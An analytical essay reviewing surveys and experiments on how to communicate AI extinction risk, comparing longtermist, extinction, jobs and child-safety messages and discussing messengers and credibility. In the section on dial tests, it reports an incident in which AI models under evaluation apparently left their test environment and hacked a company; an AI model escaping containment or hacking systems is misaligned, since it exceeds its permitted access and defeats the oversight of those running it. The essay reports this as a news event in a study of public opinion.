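It is harder to say what the change would mean for a campaign. Participants compared two differences, and a reminder that survivors could recover can change the comparison by making the death of 80% seem less terrible, without making extinction seem any worse. For example, someone might rate the badness of extinction at 100 and, after thinking about recovery, lower their rating for the death of 80% from 51 to 49. They would now count among those who find extinction uniquely bad, even though they are no more alarmed about extinction than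 before.

The utopia version had the largest effect, which the researchers attribute to the quality of the promised future. That probably explains most of the difference, but the utopia version also presented recovery as certain, whereas the reminder presented it only as possible. The utopia version also described extinction more fully, adding that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever.

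The effect of a message about lost potential also depends on what the audience expects the future to be like. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a better future considered extinction worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51. On average, though, participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. People who expect decline may not see losing humanity's future as much of a loss, so a campaigner would first have to persuade them that the future could be good.

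The researchers also put the question to people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In the plain version, 24 of the 28 (86%) who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 19–23% of the general public. That is a large gap, even allowing for the tiny sample. People who write warnings about AI may find the loss of the future so obviously terrible that they misjudge how others will react to it.

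### Agreement until the bill arrives

A researcher helping MacAskill with his planned book surveyed 403 college-educated Americans about two longtermist passages. The first argued that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive today, that politicians neglect them, and that society can help them, partly by preventing human extinction. It said extinction would destroy humanity's potential for a great future. This is close to a long-term-potential message, but the passage named climate change, nuclear war and biotechnology as dangers, not AI. The second passage argued for creating as many good lives as possible and eventually spreading through the galaxy.

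Participants agreed more with the first passage, on concern for future people, than with the second, on a grand destiny in space. Average agreement was 5.50 and 4.28 respectively on a 7-point scale, though the order and wording of the passages may have affected the difference. Participants also doubted that more people would be better. Asked to choose between two equally happy civilizations, 74 strongly preferred the one with a billion people per generation and 34 the one with ten billion. Many of the 74 gave crowding or scarce resources as their reason, although the question had ruled both out.

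People were less supportive of helping future generations when it meant higher taxes. Agreement with the statement that "we should do more to help future generations" averaged 6.03, while agreement with a tax increase of five percentage points that would benefit only future generations averaged 4.25, barely above neutral. The tax question is probably the better guide to political support, since few people will openly say that future generations deserve less help.

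The survey had no control group, and everyone answered after reading an argument in favor, so it can't show that either passage changed anyone's mind. When participants explained whether people today can affect the world a thousand years from now, more than half mentioned climate change or the environment. In a campaign about AI, a speech about protecting future generations may therefore leave its audience thinking about climate change unless it mentions AI early and repeatedly.

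### Ten minutes of philosophy

In *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) gave Americans much longer arguments and compared them with control groups. Some participants read four pages from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, and others watched the first ten minutes of one of his lectures. Readers had to stay on each page for at least a minute and took about seven minutes on average, while viewers took nearly 12. In the first two experiments, the control group filled in a personality questionnaire instead.

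Afterwards, everyone rated seven statements from 0 to 100, including "Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time." They rated each statement for four periods, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 years ahead. The researchers then measured one other outcome in each experiment. The table gives effect sizes (d) relative to the control group.

| Experiment | Message | Effect on beliefs | Effect on the further outcome |
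|---|---|---|---|
| First (1,033 people) | Book | 0.21 | Legal reform: 0.06 |
| | Lecture | 0.43 | Legal reform: 0.30 |
| Second (969 people) | Book and written reflection | 0.09 | Donations: 0.21 |
| | Lecture | 0.21 | Donations: 0.19 |
| Third (844 people) | Lecture | 0.23 | Effort: about 0 |

Chance could easily explain the book's effects on legal reform in the first experiment and on beliefs in the second. The lecture's effect on beliefs was more consistent. It appeared in every experiment, though it was only about half as large in the later ones as in the first. The third experiment is the fairest test of this effect because its control group watched a different philosophy lecture, also about ten minutes long. The longtermist lecture still produced a higher average, 71 out of 100 against 66. Some of the five-point difference may come from participants repeating what they had just heard,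 since the belief statements closely follow the lecture's subject.

The result for legal reform is the most relevant to campaigners. Participants said how strongly they supported reforms to protect people living 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now. The lecture clearly raised support for protecting people 1,000 or more years away, whom an ordinary law is least likely to reach. Its effect for people 100 years away was smaller, at 0.13, and may have been due to chance. Perhaps participants already cared about the next century, so their support had less room to increase.

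In the second experiment, participants decided how much of a possible $10 prize they would give to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that works to protect humanity's future. Only one randomly chosen participant would receive the money, so giving away the whole prize had an expected cost of about a cent. The people who read the book gave more than the control group even though their beliefs had barely changed. Writing a short reflection on the text may have made them feel they ought to give, or they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

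In the third experiment, participants could raise money for the same charity by searching pages of numbers for those with an odd first digit and an even second digit. Each completed page earned the charity 10 to 30 cents, and participants could take on up to 15 pages. The lecture had changed what people said about the future but not how much of this tedious work they would do for it, as both groups averaged about 3.4 pages.

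The paper's abstract nevertheless lists "cognitive investment" among the things the arguments influenced. The claim rests on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here longtermist beliefs. The lecture raised beliefs by 5.3 points, and each extra point went with about 0.04 more pages, so the analysis credits the lecture with roughly

5.3 × 0.04 ≈ 0.2 pages.

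But nobody randomly assigned the beliefs themselves. People who care about future generations may be more diligent or more generous to begin with. If so, raising someone's score with a lecture would not make them work harder. The lecture group did no extra work overall, which makes this explanation more likely than the researchers' account, unless the lecture also discouraged people in some other way that cancelled the benefit.

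### Why a slogan is a different thing

A ten-minute lecture is about 1,500 words long, which gives the lecturer time to support each step and answer the obvious doubts. A one-line message can't do much of this. It can only draw on beliefs the listener already has, so a slogan about lost potential will work best on people who already think the future will be good and that it matters. The experimental conditions also favored the longer argument, because paid participants sat through it. Most people who came across the same lecture online would presumably have left within a minute.

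In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law and colleagues (2024) changed attitudes with just a single sentence about whether action would help. They told 1,803 Americans that experts were either 10% or 90% certain that present efforts could reduce future dangers. Those who read the 90% version scored higher on the same scale of longtermist beliefs and supported legal reform more (d = 0.24 for both). That matches the lecture's effect on beliefs in the later experiments. An earlier experiment with 960 people had found smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

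The larger experiment had no neutral group, so the 10% sentence may have discouraged people as much as the 90% sentence encouraged them. Either way, hope seems to matter for this kind of message. Describing a magnificent future while implying that nobody can save it may be less effective than making a modest case for a rule that would help.

The same researchers also found signs that people give little weight to the number of future people. In one study, participants on average treated a 50% chance of saving one person today as equal to a 65.5% chance of saving one person 100,000 years from now. When a separate sample could save ten people in the distant future instead of one, the average fell only to 62.7%. It would have fallen to between 6% and 7%, about a tenth, if participants had given each additional life the same weight. These averages exclude the majority of participants, who did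 not have a clear switching point at every time period, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, they give campaigners no reason to expect that "trillions of future people" will persuade more listeners than "our grandchildren".

### The experiment nobody has published

These studies don't directly compare warnings that AI could kill everyone with warnings that it could cost humanity its long-term future, and such a comparison still appears to be missing from research on AI messages. Trippenbach and colleagues compared existential risk with jobs, children and other everyday themes, and Syropoulos and colleagues tried to raise concern for future generations in general. Rethink Priorities has said on Manifund that its next studies will probably focus more on AI, but as an alternative to general messages about effective altruism.

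The indirect evidence tends to support Alexander's advice for a short public message. Most people judge a catastrophe mainly by its deaths unless prompted to do otherwise, and the word "longtermism" is unpopular, though many people mildly share the view it describes. But his central claim, that "you and everyone you know might die" is the more persuasive pitch, is still a guess, although it fits the evidence. MacAskill's view also has some support, since mentioning the future can change people's judgments and a message about grandchildren was among the best in Rethink Priorities' early tests.

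The size of the difference is even less certain than its direction. The reminder in Schubert and colleagues' experiment worked in a question that set extinction beside a catastrophe with survivors. In a matched pair of AI messages, both versions would describe extinction and neither would offer that contrast, so a jump of 27 points is not a sensible forecast. If changing the closing sentence had about half the effect that the lecture had on beliefs in the later experiments, d would be roughly 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a researcher would need

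2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

people in each group, more than three times as many as saw the lecture in any of the experiments.

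## Extinction messages against jobs, children and other harms

Campaigners who leave out the distant future still have to decide whether to warn that AI could kill everyone or to talk about more immediate harms, such as unemployment or chatbots that befriend children. When Trippenbach and colleagues showed Americans messages of both kinds in October 2025, messages about jobs and children ranked highest and those about existential risk ranked last. They concluded that campaigns should begin with present harms. Their ranking probably shows which messages people prefer, but the scoring method makes it much weaker evidence about whether extinction warnings persuade anyone.

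### Six themes, three messages each

The Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, ran the test together. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Seismic as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Over two days, the organizations surveyed 1,063 people recruited through five panel providers, and they weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. The 18 messages covered children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

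The messages also used different tactics. Some stated a risk, while others appealed to consensus or told a very short story, such as "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, which the researchers attribute partly to inflation and the cost of living. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied less than those of any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest.

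The middle of the ranking does not fit well with the researchers' claim that concrete, immediate dangers beat abstract ones. Messages about inequality and mental health problems, which many people already live with, did worse than messages about weapons of mass destruction, which few Americans have experienced. The researchers suspect that worries about global security raised the weapons scores. The weapons messages were probably also the test's closest equivalent to a catastrophe framing, and they beat the extinction theme. This may be because people find it easier to believe in a disaster that leaves survivors, or because they have heard about nuclear weapons all their lives.

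### What a MaxDiff score measures

With 15 questions of four messages each, every participant saw 60 messages, counting repeats. Each of the 18 therefore appeared 60/18 ≈ 3.3 times per person, or about 3,500 times in the whole survey. The simplest way to score a message is

(times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown.

A message scores +1 if everyone always picks it as best and −1 if everyone always picks it as worst. It scores zero if people pick it as best and worst equally often, or never pick it. Researchers often use more complex models, but this simple score is enough to see what the method can and can't show.

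Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once. The table uses invented numbers to show their choices, then two possibilities for how many percentage points each message would add to the share of people signing a petition, compared with no message.

| Message | Best | Worst | Score | Effect on signing, case A | Effect on signing, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 | +12 | +6 |
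| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 | +11 | +3 |
| Weapons | 20 | 30 | −0.10 | +10 | 0 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −0.35 | +9 | −4 |

In case A, the extinction message works well and is only slightly less effective than the others. In case B, it drives people away. The MaxDiff scores are compatible with both cases because respondents never compared a message with no message. The scores also add up to zero because every question produces one best and one worst choice, so some messages would score below zero even if all of them were excellent.

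A low score therefore means only that people found a message less compelling than the others shown. Trippenbach and colleagues go further and write that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". A control group and a real petition could have supported that conclusion, but forced choices alone cannot.

An average score also doesn't show how many people liked a message best. In the example, 10 people thought the extinction message was the best of the four, but a message with no best picks and 35 worst picks would have the same score of −0.35. A campaign that needs a majority to back a law should worry about the 45 people who put extinction last, while a small organization looking for volunteers might be happy with the 10 who put it first.

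### Can three messages stand for a theme?

With about 3,500 appearances per message, chance differences between participants matter very little. If people chose at random, the 95% margin of error on a message's score would be

1.96 × √(0.5 / 3,500) ≈ 0.02.

The true margin of error is somewhat larger because the same people answered repeatedly and the researchers weighted their answers. Still, another survey testing the same 18 messages on similar people would probably produce much the same ranking.

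Another survey with different messages might not. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about extinction warnings in general has a sample of three, however many people rate them. Suppose the scores of messages within a theme typically differ from their average by 0.15. The margin of error for a theme, treating its messages as a random sample of all those that somebody might have written, is then

4.30 × 0.15 / √3 ≈ 0.37.

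The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three messages are too few to estimate well how much messages vary. With ten messages per theme, the margin would shrink to about 0.11. The figure of 0.15 is invented. Surveying more people would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from using so few messages.

The mental health theme shows how much one message can affect a theme's average. The two messages other than the therapist line averaged zero, meaning people chose them as best and worst about equally often. If the therapist line scored −0.30, for example, it would have lowered the theme's average to −0.10. A reader of the theme scores might conclude that Americans don't care much about AI and mental health, when they may just have disliked one odd sentence.

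Something similar could have happened with existential risk. A writer can warn of extinction by quoting scientists who fear it, explaining how it might happen, or telling readers that their own children would die. Three messages can't cover that range, especially when they also differ in tactic. The researchers found that a message's theme mattered more than its tactic, which makes a fluke less likely, but that finding comes from the same few messages.

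People who repeat the result have tended to drop its qualifications. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the theme came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal for a new AI communications body, repeats the abstract's claim, although it adds that the study is a single report arguing for one strategy.

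### A British trial with the same loser

A separate experiment supports the low ranking of extinction. According to the 2026 essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research organization Social Change Lab ran a randomized, preregistered trial in March 2026 that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

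Separate research groups in America and Britain, using different methods, both found that extinction messages ranked lowest. Their results differ more on which messages work best. In Britain, the environment scored far above jobs, but it wasn't among the six American themes. The American focus groups may help explain the difference. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone can therefore find a warning about unemployment very compelling and respond by retraining rather than by seeking political action.

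The top harm scored exactly 100, so the researchers probably scaled the index to the best performer. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study, but that total includes people who read about other harms, so it can't show how many signed because of extinction.

The trial may also have had too few people to distinguish between similar messages. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned to divide participants among eight conditions. If the final trial did so equally, each group had about 430 people. If a quarter of people sign a petition, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed smaller ones. Social Change Lab also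 warns in the proposal that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail to mobilize anyone outside it.

The essay, by a technology founder new to AI safety, finds the same pattern in protests. In February 2026, about 300 people joined a demonstration in London, the largest that the campaign group PauseAI had held. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The two are hard to compare, because signing a petition is much easier than marching through London, and the town's residents could see exactly what they would win. They may also have cared only about their electricity bills. The founder concedes that people fighting data centers aren't protesting against AI in the abstract.

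### Why extinction might fail to move people

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction warnings. They admit that they inferred these explanations from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

One possible explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of one's own mortality sets off mental defenses, which may include pushing the thought away. A reader might therefore dismiss a warning about extinction without judging whether it is true. But the rest of the study fits this explanation poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, and they did better than existential risk. When the focus groups discussed children, participants kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides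 had been linked to chatbots in news reports. Thinking about those deaths seems to have made participants more engaged. These were other people's deaths, though, so the theory could still hold for warnings about the reader's own death.

Another explanation is that people have poor intuitions about exponential growth. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every month reaches 4,096 after a year, but a person who expects it to grow by the same amount each month will predict 13. Someone who thinks about AI this way will find it hard to believe that a clumsy chatbot could have dangerous successors within a few years. This may weaken messages that depend on rapid progress, but it should also weaken warnings about jobs. A worker who expects AI to replace them soon must also believe that it will improve quickly, unless it can already do the work.

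The last explanation is that extinction lacks a personal connection. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and nearly everyone can do that with a message about work or children. The essay makes a slightly different argument about storytelling, that if everyone dies, there is nobody to rescue and no part for the reader to play. The two claims differ because a reader can feel personally threatened and powerless at the same time.

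Existential-risk messages may score low because they lack immediate personal stakes, and this is the explanation campaigners could do most about. Trippenbach and colleagues describe extinction as one of several "diffuse or long-term threats" without such stakes. Yet, as Alexander pointed out, campaigners can describe the threat as the reader's own death. Only a message about humanity's distant descendants is necessarily long-term. If the existential-risk messages described a threat to humanity in general, their low scores may be weak evidence about how Alexander's "you and everyone you know" would perform.

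Avoidance of death and lack of personal connection also lead to opposite predictions. If people reject extinction messages because they don't want to think about dying, a more personal version should do worse, but if they reject them because they see no connection with their own lives, it should do better. Both explanations could be true of different people, but a researcher who accepts both can explain almost any failure afterwards. Randomly assigning people to read either "Humanity could become extinct" or "You and your family could die" would help to distinguish the two explanations.

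Evidence suggests that personal details do help, at least in longer texts. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about AI harms. Every story raised concern, but those with identifiable victims raised it more than those with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The therapist line was also a personal story, but it did badly. One sentence may be too short to make readers care about a character, or people may be moved by a story that they wouldn't choose as the most compelling argument.

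### Campaigning on one harm to prevent another

Trippenbach and colleagues still think catastrophe matters. They plan to campaign on harms that already worry the public in order to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. For example, outrage about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to mandatory safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. A government could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. They compare this with how separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy became a single political cause, "the environment", though they treat the comparison as an aid to thinking, not a prediction.

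The researchers argue partly that extinction warnings have already had a chance to work. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, but the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety that November hardly affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more in August 2025, after news of Raine's death. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilization. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because actual deaths produce news in a way that a possible extinction doesn't.

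The researchers also have doubts about their own plan. A campaign about chatbots and children might end with age limits, parental controls or content warnings, which could satisfy the public without giving regulators broader powers. Companies might also respond by portraying the whole subject as a moral panic. The researchers say the wider benefits will appear only if campaigners deliberately present each harm as a sign that AI needs more general rules.

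An auditor who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm needs access to the model and the power to delay its release, and both would also help catch a more dangerous system. But the auditor could do that job well without testing whether the model can deceive its developers or copy itself to another computer. The rules would have to require those tests, and parents who joined the campaign to protect their children might not notice if the tests were missing.

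The essay offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public anger over the death of the teenager Molly Russell helped to produce the law, which now covers far more than the material she saw, and the government has extended it to AI chatbots. A law can therefore outgrow the harm that inspired it, but this one has so far grown mostly to cover other online harms. The essay calls the overlap with rules for the most advanced AI the least proven part of its argument.

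Another of the essay's examples may count against the strategy. In 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots and SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Both passed in the same session, so the chatbot law can't have served as the foundation for SB 53. Legislators seem to have been willing to address catastrophe without first spending years on a narrower harm.

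### The case for saying it outright

People who favor stating the extinction risk directly mostly make arguments that a message test can't settle. They worry that an advocate who talks to a legislator only about bioweapons this year, then says next year that AI may kill everyone, could lose credibility by seeming to have hidden something. They also argue that audiences are good at noticing embarrassment. If advocates treat extinction as shameful to mention, listeners will learn that serious people don't discuss it, whereas a calm and open statement gives them permission to take it seriously.

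They also think that how a problem is described shapes the solution. Politicians who believe AI mainly threatens jobs will write laws about jobs. Even a safety bill can mislead if it implies that annual company reports are enough to deal with a technology that might kill everyone. Some of these advocates accept that a bill openly aimed at preventing extinction might be less likely to pass, but they would take that risk because the bill would change the debate and would do more good if it became law.

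One reasonable objection is that politicians may have become more willing to listen mainly because AI has improved so much, in which case blunt advocates deserve less credit. Another is that directness is only honest if it matches the speaker's beliefs. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% should say it is a serious possibility, not that everyone will die.

The best examples of direct warnings succeeding involve audiences that had time to listen. After the Harvard event described by Kestin and Soares, 96% of respondents agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority, and those who knew least about the subject beforehand tended to raise their estimates of the risk most. In Britain, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred members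 of Parliament from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Neither example had a control group, and a member of Parliament in a private meeting can ask questions that a voter scrolling past an advertisement can't. The essay accepts that this approach is useful with politicians and objects only to using it to build a mass movement.

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, instead attributes the public's indifference to a "massive awareness gap", as he told The Philadelphia Inquirer. His group wants to close it with the help of online video makers. If he is right, extinction ranks low partly because people have rarely heard it explained well, and more explanation could improve its score. Repeating the warning will achieve much less if people already understand it and find it remote. A ranking from two days in October 2025 is consistent with both explanations. Jain's 2026 poll only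 partly supports Miotti's explanation, since far more voters thought extinction from AI likely than named AI as a top issue.

Campaigners can use more than one kind of message. The essay's title is an objection to opening with extinction, which leaves room to mention it later, and the script that did best in the 2026 dial tests by Engagious moved from current problems to emerging and then future ones. To test whether this order helps, a researcher could give one group a message about children, another a message about extinction, a third both together, and a control group neither. The most useful question afterwards would be whether people support a rule that does nothing for children, such as a requirement to test powerful models for the ability to escape human control. If the message about children raised support for that rule too, the case for starting with present harms would be much stronger.

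## Whether people believe the warning

Extinction warnings may rank low because the danger seems remote, or because many people think the warnings are untrue. A survey that measures only worry can't distinguish between these explanations. A warning about AI may frighten people who don't believe it, as a horror film can. Many people also believe the warning without being very alarmed. In Jain's 2026 poll, many voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as a top issue.

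Belief depends on the speaker as well as the claim. A listener may trust a scientist's honesty but think she has misjudged the danger. Listeners may also suspect that a chief executive is right even if they doubt his motives.

### What the doubters wrote in 2023

In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk and 26% disagreed. To find out why people disagreed, its researchers David Moss and Lance Bush recruited a new sample of 1,101 American adults through Prolific and asked them to explain their answers in their own words. This time 342 people (about 31%) disagreed. The researchers didn't weight this smaller sample to match the population, so the higher figure doesn't show that opposition had grown.

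Bush sorted the 342 explanations into themes, and Moss then reviewed them and coded them a second time. One explanation could fall under several themes, so the percentages overlap.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
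| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Moss and Bush coded only what people explicitly wrote. Someone who wrote that AI was nothing to worry about would not count as rejecting the idea that AI could cause extinction, though they probably did, so the 23.4% is best read as a minimum. It amounts to about 80 people, or 7% of the full sample. The other 93% did not necessarily believe AI could cause extinction. The researchers did not formally code the explanations of people who agreed, and a person can support precautions against a danger they consider very unlikely.

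The largest theme, other priorities, also includes some disbelief. Many people who mentioned other priorities thought that climate change or war was more urgent. But one participant called pandemics and resource wars "much more realistic threats", and so was judging how real the danger from AI is as well as how urgent.

People who said that AI was not a threat yet rarely explained why preparations could wait until it became one. One complained that Apple's voice assistant, Siri, couldn't even take dictation reliably. AI has improved a lot since 2023, so fewer people would probably give this reason now, though some may have switched to a different objection.

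People may not know why they disagree, and when a researcher asks, they come up with something that sounds sensible. The Center for AI Safety's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is easy to object to. A person who just dislikes alarming talk about technology might write that nuclear war is worse, but would still disagree if the comparison were gone. Moss acknowledges this problem and suggests experiments with different messages. For example, a researcher could remove the comparison from a random half of the statements. If agreement rose, the comparison was probably a real reason for disagreeing. If agreement stayed the same and people gave new reasons, the objections to the comparison were probably rationalizations.

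Some of the participants who rejected extinction still worried about AI. One thought that governments using it against their own people were a much greater danger. A warning about extinction may lose such people, while a warning about a lesser catastrophe might keep them. Moss raised the possibility of a trade-off between how severe a message is and how plausible it seems. Suppose that 30% of readers believe an extinction message and that it raises support for regulation by 20 percentage points among them, with no effect on anyone else. A catastrophe message raises support by only 12 points among believers, but 60% of readers believe it. The overall effects are

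0.30 × 20 = 6 points for extinction, and 0.60 × 12 = 7.2 points for catastrophe.

If 40% believed the extinction message, its effect would be 8 points, making it the most effective message. These numbers are invented, and no published experiment on AI messages appears to provide real ones. But they illustrate why a campaigner might gain more by making an extinction warning more believable than by making it more frightening.

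### Three executives, then one incident

Engagious tried to make catastrophe believable in two rounds of dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, on July 28 and 29, 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Because the script named all three men together, the test can't show whether conservatives distrusted one of them, distrusted all of them, or would have doubted the danger whoever described it.

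In the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious used a real event instead of the executives. According to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that models it was evaluating had left their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident before their session, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that they stopped dismissing future catastrophes as implausible fearmongering.

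The incident may have worked by answering particular objections. Some of Rethink Priorities' participants thought that AI can only do what its programmers intend. Anyone who thinks so has to reconsider after hearing about a model that got out of a test, as does anyone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away. But the incident killed nobody, and hacking one company falls far short of killing everyone. It also doesn't address the most common kind of objection in 2023, that problems such as climate change should come before AI.

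The dial tests are weak evidence that the incident caused the change. Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the August participants may have been easier to persuade. Engagious also added the admission about science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Listeners who find the early part of a script sensible may be more willing to believe what comes later.

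Even if the new passage made the difference, it may have worked because it was vivid rather than because it was true. The July script appealed to authority, while the August one told a story that was easy to follow. The stories in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* raised concern even though the researchers drafted them with ChatGPT. To test the two explanations, a researcher could randomly assign people to the executives' warning, the true story, or a similar story openly presented as fiction. If the fictional story made catastrophe seem as plausible as the true one did, vividness would be the better explanation.

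Participants who used AI could check the discarded line about people getting dumber against their own lives. They didn't think AI was making them dumber, so the line didn't move them, though they worried about AI's effects on children. Nobody can check a prediction of extinction this way, so listeners have to rely on the speaker, the argument, or events that seem to support the prediction.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script that opposed the safety script, and participants doubted many of its claims about longer lives, food production and the economy. They didn't believe that AI would solve its own energy problem either. Perhaps they distrusted any large claim about the future, in which case their doubts in July about catastrophe were not specific to catastrophe.

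Liberals and conservatives also had different doubts about the remedy. Conservatives reluctantly accepted government regulation after hearing about the risks, but because they mistrusted bureaucracy, they preferred specific measures, such as a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, to "more regulation". They worried more than liberals about other countries, especially China, getting control of chips. Some conservative men feared that the United States would restrain itself while China did not, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals worried that companies would break the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

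Engagious names no client in its summary, and there appears to be no public information about who, if anyone, commissioned the tests. Engagious ran the tests to find a persuasive case for safety rules, so it had more need to know which script worked than why it worked.

The incident may affect audiences differently now. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reported in October that fears of losing control of AI had "burst into the national conversation" after the hack. Listeners who have already heard about it won't be surprised, but may need less persuading that it happened. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares public attitudes to AI with attitudes to nuclear energy, where prominent events have strongly affected views on regulation. If AI follows the same pattern, news of real incidents could change opinion more than any campaign script, and could also change the baseline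 against which researchers measure the next one.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied who delivers the same warning of AI catastrophe, such as a scientist, an executive or a politician. Engagious changed the messenger and the evidence together. The Existential Risk Observatory's pre-post study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, used items including a video of Musk and a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's views. These differed in content as well as speaker, so comparing them can't show whom people find more believable.

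*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) randomized the messenger for a milder subject, AI's effect on the environment. The study assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four texts. Two texts described how AI can save energy, and two described how much it uses. In each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

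The text about energy use lowered the average by 28.4 points when attributed to a scientist and 30.4 when attributed to a news outlet. The text about saving energy raised it by 20.4 points with the scientist and 20.7 with the news outlet. The content therefore mattered much more than its supposed source. Of the many outcomes, only interest in an AI-enabled fridge showed a statistically significant difference between the two sources, and that could well be due to chance.

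The findings on regulation are less certain. The scientist's text about energy use raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by 7.6 points on a scale of the same length. The average for both messengers was 5.4, so the news outlet's text raised support by about 3 points if the groups were of similar size. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real advantage of several points for scientists.

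The design also made a large difference between messengers unlikely. The news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions drew on scientific authority, and neither messenger had an obvious reason to mislead. Executives who warn about their own products, by contrast, have a lot at stake. Readers can also look up figures for energy use, so they have less reason to ask who is making the claim than they would with a prediction of catastrophe.

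*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about what scientists agree on increased support for beneficial uses of AI. An honest consensus message about extinction would be harder to write because AI researchers disagree widely about the risk. A campaigner could truthfully say that many of them take it seriously, but this is a weaker claim. Nobody seems to have tested how much weaker its effect would be.

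In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported a survey in which one in five American adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Others trusted sources including AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. But ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys from 2023 to 2025 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which Americans viewed AI scientists with more suspicion than climate scientists or scientists in general.

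That suspicion came mainly from a fear that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. People who distrust AI scientists for this reason may readily believe one who says the technology is dangerous, since they partly think so already. They might be less willing to believe the same scientist's assurance that a new model is safe. We can't tell these reactions apart from answers to a general question about trust, so low trust in AI scientists is not good evidence that their warnings would fail.

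People usually believe an admission that seems to hurt the person making it, and a warning from an AI executive can look like one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares warnings from AI companies to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios says people outside the companies increasingly hear such statements as a safety alarm. But in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that some companies spread alarm to advertise how powerful their technology is, or to obtain rules that would block free, open-source competitors.

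Listeners who share Ng's suspicion will take the warning as a sales pitch, while others may take it as a confession. This could explain the split between conservatives and liberals in July, but Engagious' results can't confirm it. An experiment could test this by attributing the same warning to a current executive, a former employee with no shares in the company, or a university scientist, then asking participants separately about the speaker's motives and how likely the disaster is. If suspicion of motives is the problem, the former employee should be more persuasive than the executive.

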